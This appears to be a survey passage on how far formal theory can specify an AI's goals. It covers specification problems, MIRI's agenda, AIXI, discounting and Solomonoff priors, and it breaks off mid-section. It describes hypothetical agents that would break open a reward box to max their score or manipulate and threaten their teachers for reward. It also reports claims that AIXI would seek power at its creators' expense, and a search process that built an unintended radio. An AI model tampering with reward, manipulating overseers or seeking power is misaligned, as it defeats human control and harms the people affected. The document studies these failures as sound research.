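# How Far Formal Theory Can Specify an AI's Goals and Design

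## What a full specification of an AI would have to contain

A formal specification of an artificial intelligence (AI) states, in mathematics or in code with one fixed meaning, what the system is to do or how engineers are to build it. Ordinary software often has only a partial specification, and programmers fill in the rest with their own judgement. Researchers have asked whether a specification of a general AI, meaning one that can pursue goals across many kinds of task, could describe the system's goal, starting beliefs and way of deciding so completely that its builders would not have to guess. Philosophers, computer scientists and decision theorists (who study what makes a choice a good one) have each supplied parts of an answer. Theorems settle some of the choices in such a specification, but others still depend on judgement, and a wrong judgement about a very capable system could do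 a great deal of harm.

### Basic terms

An agent is anything that receives observations and takes actions. A household thermostat, about the simplest example, observes the temperature and can turn the heater on or off. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history of actions and observations. The thermostat's policy fits on one line (heater on below 20 degrees, off otherwise) and depends only on the latest reading.

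A thermostat written that way contains no goal. Its designer had the goal, worked out which policy would serve it, and put only that policy into the device. This is easy with two actions and one sensor. A chess program built the same way would need an entry for every position, and a general AI would need one for every situation it could meet. So designers of more capable systems write down a goal and a procedure, and the machine computes its policy from them.

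The two standard ways to specify a goal are a reward and a utility function. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. A reward-driven thermostat might lose one point a minute for each degree its reading differs from 20°C. A utility function assigns a value to whole histories or states of the world. For example, it could score an entire winter in the house on both comfort and the gas bill. The thermostat's reward depends only on the sensor, so a freezing room with a candle under the sensor can earn the same reward as a warm room. A utility function over states of the house could distinguish the two rooms, but only if someone could define "the room is warm" in terms that the machine's model of the house contains.

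The agent also needs initial beliefs, called a prior, which are the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. For example, a thermostat that plans ahead must estimate how quickly the house loses heat. Before the first night it might give probability 0.7 to thick walls and 0.3 to thin ones, and revise these as readings come in. If it gave thin walls a probability of zero, no number of cold nights would raise it, because the standard rule for revising probabilities multiplies the old probability, and zero times anything is zero.

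With a goal and beliefs in place, the textbook recipe is to maximise expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | e, a) × U(w), summed over all possible worlds w

For each action a, the agent multiplies the utility U(w) of every possible world w by the probability of that world, given the evidence e and supposing that the agent does a, and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. The formula is incomplete because people still disagree about what "supposing that the agent does a" should mean.

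A full specification is a formal specification that leaves no choice of goal or design to the person who implements it. An open choice is a part of a specification that a designer must guess or judge because no theorem or accepted principle settles it. The thermostat's 20 degrees is an open choice because no theorem yields that number. A full specification can still be wrong, because its author may have settled the open choices with bad guesses.

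### Two problems with one name

In machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data, "the specification problem" usually has a narrow meaning. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes specification as conveying to a learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. The designers write an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing, and training adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve the score. The formula is normally a proxy, a measurable goal used in place of the intended one.

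Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, which here are to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds into the robot, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is running. One of their real cases is a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, and the tool used resemblance to people Amazon had already hired as a proxy. After several months, the engineers discovered that it gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

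The wide problem is how much theory can settle about an AI's goals and design. Even if every proxy were perfect, someone would still have had to choose what kinds of hypothesis the system can consider, how it weighs them and how it gets from beliefs to actions. Rudner and Toner point out that the word "specification" can cover other parts of the design too, but they set those parts aside. Their narrow problem also assumes that an ideal specification exists, at least hypothetically, against which to measure the other two levels. In the wide problem that assumption is in doubt, because the ideal may be impossible to state. A developer can also catch a bad proxy by watching the system misbehave, as Amazon's engineers did, whereas someone who asks what theory can fix in advance has no system to watch yet.

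### The test of unlimited computing power

One way to test whether part of an AI's design is still an open problem is to assume away every practical obstacle and see whether anything is still missing. Nate Soares described this test in a 2015 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the mathematical theory behind safe AI. He argued that if a programmer could not say how to write the program even with a computer the size of Jupiter, she is probably not ready to design a practical approximation either. Her difficulty must come from a missing idea, because such a computer would give her all the speed and memory she needed.

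The test sorts open problems into two kinds. Some have a known solution in principle but not a practical one. Nobody could solve the others even by brute force, working through every possibility. Soares's example of the first kind is answering questions about pictures. An indestructible box displays a scene and questions about it, then scores the answers. A brute-force program would treat every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard those that conflict with the box's behavior so far and give more weight to the simpler ones that remain. Then it would give whichever answers the remaining programs predict will score highest. This is roughly a bounded version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent.

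Picture-answering passes the test only if the box is indestructible, and no real box is. The program never looks inside its hypotheses and uses only the score each one predicts. If the box could be broken open, the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to break it open and set the score to its maximum. The brute-force recipe also fails when the goal concerns things in the world instead of a score. In Soares's example of a machine told to make as much diamond as possible, the program would have to find the diamond inside its own hypotheses.

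Failing the test does not show that nobody can build the system. Soares observed that researchers were advancing neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well. In 2015 he could still call natural-language processing nowhere near solved in practice, but large trained language models have since changed that, and their developers did not wait for a theory to explain them. The test measures understanding, which Soares cared about because he wanted grounds for confidence in a system more intelligent than its makers. In addition to good results from testing the system, he wanted an account of why it would find only acceptable solutions. The success of trained systems does not undermine that argument. It does seem to weaken the stronger suggestion that a programmer who fails the test is not ready to start on a practical version, at least if "ready" means able to get something working.

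### Shannon's chess program, a case that passes

Soares uses chess to illustrate what passing looks like. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax with a person inside. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while in chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's reply is even less predictable. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) supplied the idea he was missing, that a machine doesn't need to know which move will follow if it can go through all of them.

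The rules of chess list the legal moves in every position and say which final positions count as a win, a draw or a loss. Hsu (2022), in a later edition of *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, a set of course slides, gives the scoring: 1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. Taking White's point of view, the value V of any position P then follows from three clauses:

- If the game is over in P, V(P) is the result: 1, 0 or −1.
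- If White is to move, V(P) is the highest value among the positions that White's legal moves lead to.
- If Black is to move, V(P) is the lowest value among the positions that Black's legal moves lead to.

The possible continuations form a tree, with the current position at the root and finished games at the tips. The program starts at the tips, where the rules define the values, and works back. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black has one reply that loses and another that wins. After the second, every reply leads to a draw. Black would pick the winning reply to the first move, so that move is worth −1 to White. The second is worth 0, so White plays it.

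The rules of chess supply the actions, the observations and the utility function, and the search supplies the policy. The program needs no prior, because the third clause replaces beliefs about the opponent with an assumption of best play. A small choice remains open when several moves share the top value, because the search does not rank them. In a drawn position, a move that sets a trap for a careless opponent scores 0, and so does a move that sets none. To prefer the trap, the program would need beliefs about how opponents err, which the rules of chess do not contain.

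Nobody can run a chess program that calculates every variation to the end of the game. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2017) estimates that there are 10^120 variations. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side, and a game has about 40 such pairs of moves. If two players could do the full calculation, one of them would resign or offer a draw before the first move.

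With finite computing power, the program has to stop searching before the end of the game, so its designer must choose a search depth and an evaluation function, neither of which the exact solution needed. The evaluation function is a formula for guessing how good an unfinished position is, such as a weighted count of the pieces on each side. According to the UC Irvine course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), both of Shannon's practical strategies rely on such a guess. In his Type A strategy, the program looks at every line of play to a fixed depth, say two moves by each side, applies the evaluation function f at the end, and works back by taking the highest and lowest values in turn, as before. In his Type B strategy, described in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*, the program follows forceful lines as far as it can, evaluates only positions that have settled down, and skips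 lines that look pointless. Type B requires even more judgement because the designer also has to define "settled" and "pointless".

Shannon preferred Type B because he expected Type A to be slow and to play weakly. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type A Strategy*, brute-force search did very well from the 1970s on with the help of alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result, while picking out implausible moves turned out to be difficult and error-prone. Shannon had written down the perfect solution but misjudged how best to approximate it. His mistake did little harm because bad chess programs just lose games, everyone agrees on what losing is, and programmers had decades to correct course (forty-six years, by Soares's count, from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion). A general AI has no rulebook that lists its moves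 and scores its outcomes, and its designers may have few chances to correct their mistakes.

### Bostrom's component list and MIRI's agenda

The designers of a general AI have to write its rules as well as its search procedure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists four main design choices: goal content, decision theory, epistemology (the agent's rules for forming beliefs) and ratification (human review of the AI's plans before they take effect). He held that anyone trying to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, should be able to say what they had chosen for each and why.

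*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's technical agenda, approaches the same subject through mathematics. It starts from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, formally specifying beneficial goals, and making the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns reliability, which it divides into four topics. Error tolerance and value specification bring the total to six. The two lists roughly match.

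| Bostrom's component | What the designer must decide | Nearest part of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Goal content | The objective, how to interpret its description, and whether contributors to the project get special rewards | Value specification: how an agent could learn what its operators value |
| Epistemology | The prior, other assumptions about the world, and how to reason from the fact of one's own existence and position | Realistic world-models; logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows |
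| Decision theory | How to evaluate an action the agent might take | Decision theory: what "would happen" if the agent acted otherwise than it will |
| Ratification | Whether humans review plans first, and by what procedure | Error-tolerant design: an agent with no incentive to resist correction |
| No separate entry | How an agent should judge successors more intelligent than itself | Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge |

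The ratification row fits least well. A review panel is external to the AI, and a sufficiently clever system might influence its decisions. Soares and Fallenstein instead want the agent itself to reason in a way that gives it no motive to deceive its reviewers, and they say nobody has yet formalised such reasoning.

Their agenda twice gives a recipe that sounds complete, then explains why "this is not a full specification". The first recipe is to write the preferences as a utility function and calculate how much utility the agent would produce if someone switched it on. This leaves open which possible realities the calculation covers, with what probabilities, and how to score a given model of reality. The second is to go through the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and return the best. It doesn't define what makes an action "available", or what "would happen" means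 for a deterministic program that will in fact take only one of them. These questions don't arise for Shannon's program, because the rules of chess settle them all.

Neither list is meant to be exhaustive. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that seemed tractable, that few others were working on, that bear on safety in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. A topic's absence from their agenda does not mean it is unimportant. They call program verification, the mathematical proof that code meets its specification, absolutely crucial, but they left it out because an active research community was already working on it.

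### Actions, hardware and approximation

A full specification needs a list of possible actions, but Bostrom's table has no row for it, and the agenda raises it only as a question within decision theory. The list is trivial to write for the thermostat and the chess program, but hard for a program connected to the internet. An action might be a single character sent down a wire, a whole message, or a month-long project. Thinking for another second is arguably an action too, since the world changes in the meantime. Listing only coarse actions may leave out the best ones, but listing every electrical signal gives the agent a far larger tree to search than the one in chess. The time span is a related gap, because a utility function over histories has to specify how long a history lasts.

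A full specification would also have to define the boundary of the AI's hardware. A chess program doesn't treat the computer it runs on as part of the game, but a real machine sits inside the world it acts on. Researchers call such a machine an embedded agent. Even a thermostat's electronics give off a little heat, which its own sensor picks up. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment, published by Bird and Layzell in 2002, in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. In their discussion of low-impact design, Soares and Fallenstein ask how one would tell an AI to use only its own hardware without permitting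 the makeshift radio, and they leave the question open.

The boundary between agent and environment also affects parts of the specification that seemed settled. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that expected utility is no longer straightforward to calculate when agent and environment are not separate and the agent acts many times. Causal decision theory, which is concerned with what an action brings about, has one natural extension to this setting, but evidential decision theory, which is concerned with what an action is evidence for, has two. A designer who has picked the evidential theory must still choose between them.

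Approximation is missing for a more principled reason. Soares and Fallenstein hold that a formal understanding needs both an exact statement of the problem and an explanation of why a given practical system should solve it, and that the explanation has to wait until practical systems exist. That is a reasonable way to divide the research, but it leaves a full specification incomplete. In chess, for example, the definition of perfect play does not include the evaluation function or the search depth, which people had to choose before a machine could play.

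### The parts to be written

Put together, the two lists and their gaps give the following parts, in the order in which a designer would have to write them.

1. The frame of the ideal agent: its actions, its observations, its time span and the quantity it maximises.
2. The prior: which hypotheses the agent can entertain and how much weight each has at the start.
3. The decision rule and the agent's treatment of itself: what "supposing that the agent does a" means, where the agent ends and the world begins, how it reasons when it cannot work out every consequence, and when it may trust a successor.
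4. The goal as a formula, together with a way of finding the things the formula refers to inside the agent's own model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein call this second task ontology identification.
5. Where no formula will do, an indirect specification, which defines the goal by the process that is to determine it, such as inference from human behaviour or idealised deliberation.
6. The design route from all this to a program that runs, whether engineers derive the program from theory, train it or copy a brain, with the approximations that each route needs.
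7. The checks: verification that the system meets its specification, validation that the specification says what people need, and a procedure for human review and correction.
8. A standard for when the whole is complete enough to use, since Bostrom, for one, argues that an approximate specification may do.

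## Writing the ideal agent as an equation

AIXI combines the frame, the prior and a rule for choosing actions in a single formula. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) assumes unlimited computing power, as Soares later did. Unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define exactly. Hutter proposed AIXI as a single definition covering all such tasks.

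### Actions, percepts and value

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent sends an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept made up of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. In chess the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. Hutter models both sides as Turing machines (idealised computers) that communicate only through two shared tapes. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read, whereas an embedded agent has no such separation from its environment.

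A percept may depend on the whole history so far, but not on future actions. This is a weak restriction. Unlike many learning algorithms, AIXI does not require the latest observation to contain everything relevant about the situation.

Suppose first that the designer knows the environment, and so knows the probability of every percept after every history. Call this environment μ. The value of a policy p in μ is

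V(p, μ) = Σ γₜ × E[rₜ], summed over all cycles t

Here E[rₜ] is the probability-weighted average of the reward in cycle t when p acts in μ, and the discount γₜ is the weight given to that reward. A fixed lifetime of m cycles is the special case in which γₜ is 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards.

A search like Shannon's finds the best policy, but on the environment's turns it averages the values, weighted by probability, instead of taking the lowest. In the earlier chess example, White's first move was worth −1 because one of Black's two replies won. An agent that expected Black to miss the winning reply nine times out of ten would value the move at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and prefer it to the certain draw. As Hutter says, this part is unremarkable. It is ordinary decision theory, and the difficulty is that it requires μ.

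### All computable environments at once

Nobody can give a general agent the true μ, so Hutter replaced it with a weighted average of all the environments a computer could generate. Each hypothesis is a program q for a universal Turing machine T, an idealized computer that can run any program. The program reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. A program ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^−ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments start out most probable. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. Hutter wrote the weighted average as the Greek letter ξ (xi), which gave AIXI its name.

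For example, suppose only two programs still fit everything the agent has seen, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. Action X would earn a total reward of 1 if the short program is right and 0 if the long one is. Action Y would earn 0 if the short program is right and 3 if the long one is. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 for X and 0.6 for Y, so the agent does X. In reality there would be infinitely many programs and they would be far longer, but the principle is the same.

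Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the formula in one line for an agent that lives for m cycles. With the discounts included, its action in cycle k is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [γₖrₖ + … + γₘrₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The brackets after each operator show what it ranges over. The last sum includes only those programs q for which T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

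- Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q): take every program that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly this sequence of percepts, and add up the weights. The sequence includes the actual past, so a program drops out as soon as it conflicts with the history. AIXI has no other learning procedure.
- [γₖrₖ + … + γₘrₘ]: add up the discounted rewards from now to the end of this possible future.
- Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ): starting at cycle m and working back, average over the percepts that might arrive and take the best of the actions that might precede them. The two operations alternate because the agent will have seen each percept before it chooses its next action.
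- argmax(aₖ): return the current action with the highest resulting value.

The agent performs this action, receives a percept and calculates again. The weights in the formula do not have to add up to 1, because scaling them all by the same factor would not change which action scores highest.

### What "parameter-free" leaves out

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter called his theory "parameterless" and explained that by a formal solution he meant a rigorous definition that uniquely specifies the solution. The 2003 paper uses the term "parameter-free". In 2012 Hutter contrasted AIXI with partial specifications such as Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open.

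Calling AIXI "parameter-free" is too strong if it means a full specification, as Hutter's papers show. In 2012 he wrote that fixing any finite sets of actions and percepts, any reasonable universal machine and any large finite lifetime "completely and uniquely" defines what AIXI does, so someone must make those choices first. In 2003 he wrote that the definition is unique apart from "unimportant details" and the horizon, the number of cycles the agent looks ahead.

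AIXI has no settings that an engineer would tune for chess and then retune for driving, and it assumes only that a computer could generate its environment. To run it, though, a designer would still have to supply the action and percept sets, a source of reward, the universal machine, a rule for breaking ties, a discount or lifetime, and a treatment of environments that stop producing percepts.

Hutter requires finite sets of actions and percepts, and he expects the choice of sets to introduce no bias if they are simple enough, for example all strings of length 2^16. He imagined an agent with a digital camera for input, a monitor for output and a lifetime of 2^32 cycles, or about four billion. That is far too short to try every action or meet every percept, so the agent would see most situations only once. In the formula, an action is only a string, so someone has to decide what each string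 does in the world, such as moving a limb or sending a message.

The reward arrives as part of the percept, and the formula doesn't specify who or what sends it. Hutter's first paper presented the theory as a way to handle an unknown goal as well as an unknown environment. AIXI learns about the goal from rewards, so the designer has to build a source of reward instead of writing down a goal. In 2003 Hutter expected people to be that source. In 2012 he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain that would be rewarded by teachers and also for its battery level and the condition of its body. He listed manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward among the behaviours to investigate. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose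 to give, and they extend the theory to utility functions that a user could specify.

The universal machine matters because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program for an environment by at most a constant number of bits. Hutter called the effect on AIXI slight, but each one-bit change in length doubles or halves a program's weight. If the second program in the earlier example were 4 bits long instead of 5, the scaled weights would be 2/3 and 1/3. X would be worth about 0.67 and Y 1, so the agent would switch to Y. Evidence often makes such differences fade, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that with a bad enough universal prior, AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour.

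Hutter suggested that when several actions tie for the highest value, the agent should take the first in dictionary order. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call the choice irrelevant. It makes no difference to expected reward, but it could still matter to people nearby, since two actions with the same expected reward can differ in everything that the reward does not measure.

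### Discounts and lifetimes

In 2003 Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrary element of the model. The following choice shows how much can depend on it. Option A gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing. Option B gives nothing for ten steps and then a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent knows all this, so its beliefs don't affect the choice.

With geometric discounting, a reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier. At each step, exactly one of the two options gives a reward, so their shares of the total attainable discounted reward add up to 1. B's share is γ^10, because it gives no reward in the first ten steps and a reward at every step after that. With a fixed lifetime, every step up to the end counts equally.

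| Rule | A's share | B's share | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric discounting, γ = 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | A |
| Geometric discounting, γ = 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| Lifetime of 15 steps | 0.67 | 0.33 | A |
| Lifetime of 25 steps | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |

The agent switches from A to B when γ exceeds about 0.933, or when the lifetime exceeds 20 steps. At exactly 20 steps, both options yield a total reward of 10, so the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule.

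Geometric discounting has a natural justification. If the agent has a probability γ of surviving each cycle, a reward n cycles away should have a weight of γ^n. Hutter considered this but objected that any choice of γ introduces an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which is 10 cycles at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The length of a cycle also matters, since a hundred cycles take less than two minutes at one cycle per second and more than three months at one per day.

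One way to avoid a fixed time scale is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age. Hutter saw some appeal in this, since people who are k years old do not usually plan for much more than the next k years. An agent that looked exactly as far ahead as it had already lived would choose A at the age of 15 steps and B at the age of 25. But he was uneasy about limiting foresight in advance, and he preferred a discount of 2^−K(k) for cycle k, where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. This gives the agent an effective horizon that grows faster than any computable function. However, K(k) depends on the universal machine, so the choice of machine would affect the agent's patience as well as its beliefs.

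Letting an agent's lifetime go to infinity without discounting future reward can leave it with no reward at all. Hutter describes an agent that can work for s days without reward and then take s² days of holiday, each worth one point. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn less, about two-thirds of a point per day. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 days first. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday starts, and in the infinite limit the agent works for ever and earns nothing. This happens even if the agent knows its environment perfectly. Leike and Hutter require discounts with a finite sum, which rules out this postponement.

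Hutter was unsure whether the horizon would prove to be a marginal detail, as long as it was large and simple to describe, or a central problem for planning in any AI.

### Environments that stop

Some programs print a few percepts and then never print another. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can tell which programs do this, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1.

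Mathematicians call a function that allows such a shortfall a semimeasure. Suppose that ν(x) is the probability that a sequence begins with the string x. For an ordinary probability distribution, or measure, ν(x) equals the sum of ν(xa) over every symbol a that could come next, but for a semimeasure it may be larger. One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, which predicts a string of bits, gives a probability of 1/4 to a first bit of 0 and 1/4 to a first bit of 1, so the other half is missing.

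The designer must decide what the missing half of the probability means once a utility function has to assign a value to histories that end early. It could represent a chance that the agent dies or just ignorance, or the designer could remove it by scaling up the remaining probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death.

Even for an agent that only collects rewards, the way a definition of value treats environments that end can reverse a decision. In an example from Leike and Hutter, the first action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The second gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that never end, so the agent takes the second action and gives up almost all the available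 reward. Leike and Hutter's recursive definition counts every reward as it arrives, so the agent takes the first action.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

No program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine the designer chooses. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If such a program existed, an environment could run it to predict what AIXI will do. The environment would give a reward of 0 as long as AIXI did what the program predicted, and 1 forever once AIXI did anything else. This environment is computable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some weight w. While AIXI acts as predicted, it receives no reward, so the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below w. But the expected value of an unpredicted action is at least w, because AIXI would receive the full reward from then on if this hypothesis were true. AIXI would therefore take an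 unpredicted action, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

Something that no program can compute may still be limit computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must have at least this property, or it would be useless as a guide for practical research. In 2012 Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable. They showed that by default it is not, for two reasons:

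- An exactly optimal agent has to recognise ties. If the estimated values of two actions agree to a million digits, they may still differ at the next one, so no finite calculation can establish that they are equal.
- The original definition counts only rewards in histories that continue for ever, and no finite calculation can establish that a history will.

They removed the first obstacle by accepting any policy whose value always stays within a small margin ε of the best possible, and the second by using the recursive definition. With both changes, some version of AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends this kind of result to agents that seek information, at least for finite horizons.

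Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. They prove the stronger result, that AIXI is not even limit computable, only for the original discounted version with a specially constructed machine. Their bounds do not settle whether the exactly optimal recursive version is limit computable.

The margin reduces reward only slightly, since ε can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older. But it makes the specification less complete. Many policies can lie within ε of the best, so the definition no longer specifies a single policy, and the designer must also choose ε.

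### What AIXI achieved, and what its authors claim now

Hutter proved that AIXI learns to correctly predict the results of the actions it takes in any computable environment. To choose well, an agent also needs accurate beliefs about the results of actions it does not take, and the theorem does not cover those.

Hutter also reported a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He regarded this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. He ranked policies by intelligence, defined as their expected reward under ξ. AIXI maximises this quantity, so it comes first by definition, and the ranking depends on the same horizon and universal machine as AIXI.

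Neither AIXI nor any other agent can meet the stronger guarantee of eventually doing nearly as well, in every environment, as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter's example has two possible worlds in which the first action fixes the reward for every later step. In one, action 0 gives a reward of 1 each time and action 1 gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no evidence before it acts, so whatever it does first, it earns nothing in one of the two worlds. Hutter still believed firmly that AIXI is universally optimal in some suitable sense, but he presented this as a claim that needed further support.

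The most lasting achievement may be the exactness of the definition. It let researchers work out, without building an ideal agent, how one would fail, for example by postponing endlessly or by making an irreversible first mistake.

Claims about AIXI have become more modest over time. In 2012 Hutter called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, using the quotation marks himself. Wyeth and Hutter now call it a "nearly parameter-free" description of general intelligence, and say that its focus on external rewards leaves out other kinds of agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes universal AI as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. The report presents it as "some formal grounding" for studying how AI might develop beyond human level, and examines four pathways: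 scaling up AI, new paradigms, large collectives of agents and recursive improvement.

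## Choosing what the agent believes before it has evidence

AIXI's prior assigns a weight of 2^−ℓ(q) to each program q, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Many philosophers doubt that theory can supply a prior. According to *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the establishment view is that rationality requires coherent probabilities and a fixed rule for revising them, but does not restrict the initial probabilities. Defenders of Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction think it can supply a prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) holds that the theory completes the Bayesian framework because it fixes both the hypotheses and their weights.

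### Where the weights come from

Suppose someone feeds a universal Turing machine random bits by tossing a coin. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, since every toss has to match. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x is the probability that a machine fed in this way prints something that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

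The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. A string of a million zeros has a short program, so it is much more probable than a typical string of a million coin tosses, whose program has to list nearly all the tosses. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

With this prior, a predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a computer could generate. Suppose the predictor always bets on whichever bit has more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that did not predict the true bit, and those programs drop out, so the remaining weight at least halves. The weight never falls below 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true sequence, because that program never drops out. Since the weight starts at 1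 or less, the predictor makes at most K mistakes. If the rule behind the data has a 200-bit program, that is at most 200 mistakes in a billion predictions.

Sterkenburg gives a similar result for predictions in the form of probabilities. Each prediction's score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower totals are better. If a computable rival has weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total never exceeds the rival's by more than −log₂ w. For a weight of 2^−20, the excess is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. The proof uses only the fact that the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability the rival gives it.

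The guarantee covers only computable worlds. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that these include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg finds this claim hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not bound by the computational limits that statisticians face.

### The invariance theorem

K(x) depends on the machine, since one machine may have a built-in instruction for something that takes another a thousand bits. However, any universal machine V can run programs written for another machine U if it first reads a compiler, a program that translates between them. If the compiler is c bits long, then for every string x

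K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. Switching a predictor from U to V therefore raises the limit on its mistakes by at most c. If the compiler takes 1,000 bits, the limit rises by at most 1,000 mistakes, no matter how long the sequence is.

Sterkenburg warns that the phrase "up to a constant" can hide a large difference. For two machines fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per symbol vanishes as the data grow. But if the string comes first, someone can pick a machine that makes the difference as large as they like, such as one that prints a particular million-bit string whenever its program starts with a 1. He also sets out a theorem that varying the machine gives exactly the same set of priors as varying the weights, as long as the weights are computable and positive. So choosing a machine amounts to choosing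 weights, and a "simple" hypothesis is only one with a short program on the chosen machine. Sterkenburg doubts that the guarantee depends on the preference for simplicity, since it needs only some positive weight on every hypothesis.

### Why an agent gets no such guarantee

A predictor learns the right answer whatever it guesses, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took. A false hypothesis about an action the agent never takes can therefore keep its weight indefinitely. In the same way, someone who has lunch at the same café every day can be wrong about the one across the road for life, because those lunches provide no evidence against the mistake.

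In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct universal priors that make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly, even though each prior gives some weight to every computable environment. They conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

#### The indifference prior

Take an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m cycles. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal machine U and build another, U′, that treats the first m bits of every program as a key. In cycle k, U′ flips the agent's action if the kth bit of the key is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. It then passes the result to U, which runs the rest of the program. All 2^m keys have the same length and so the same weight. If ξ is the original mixture, e a sequence of m percepts, a the agent's m actions and s the key, the new mixture is

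ξ′(e | a) = Σ 2^−m × ξ(e | a ⊕ s), summed over all keys s

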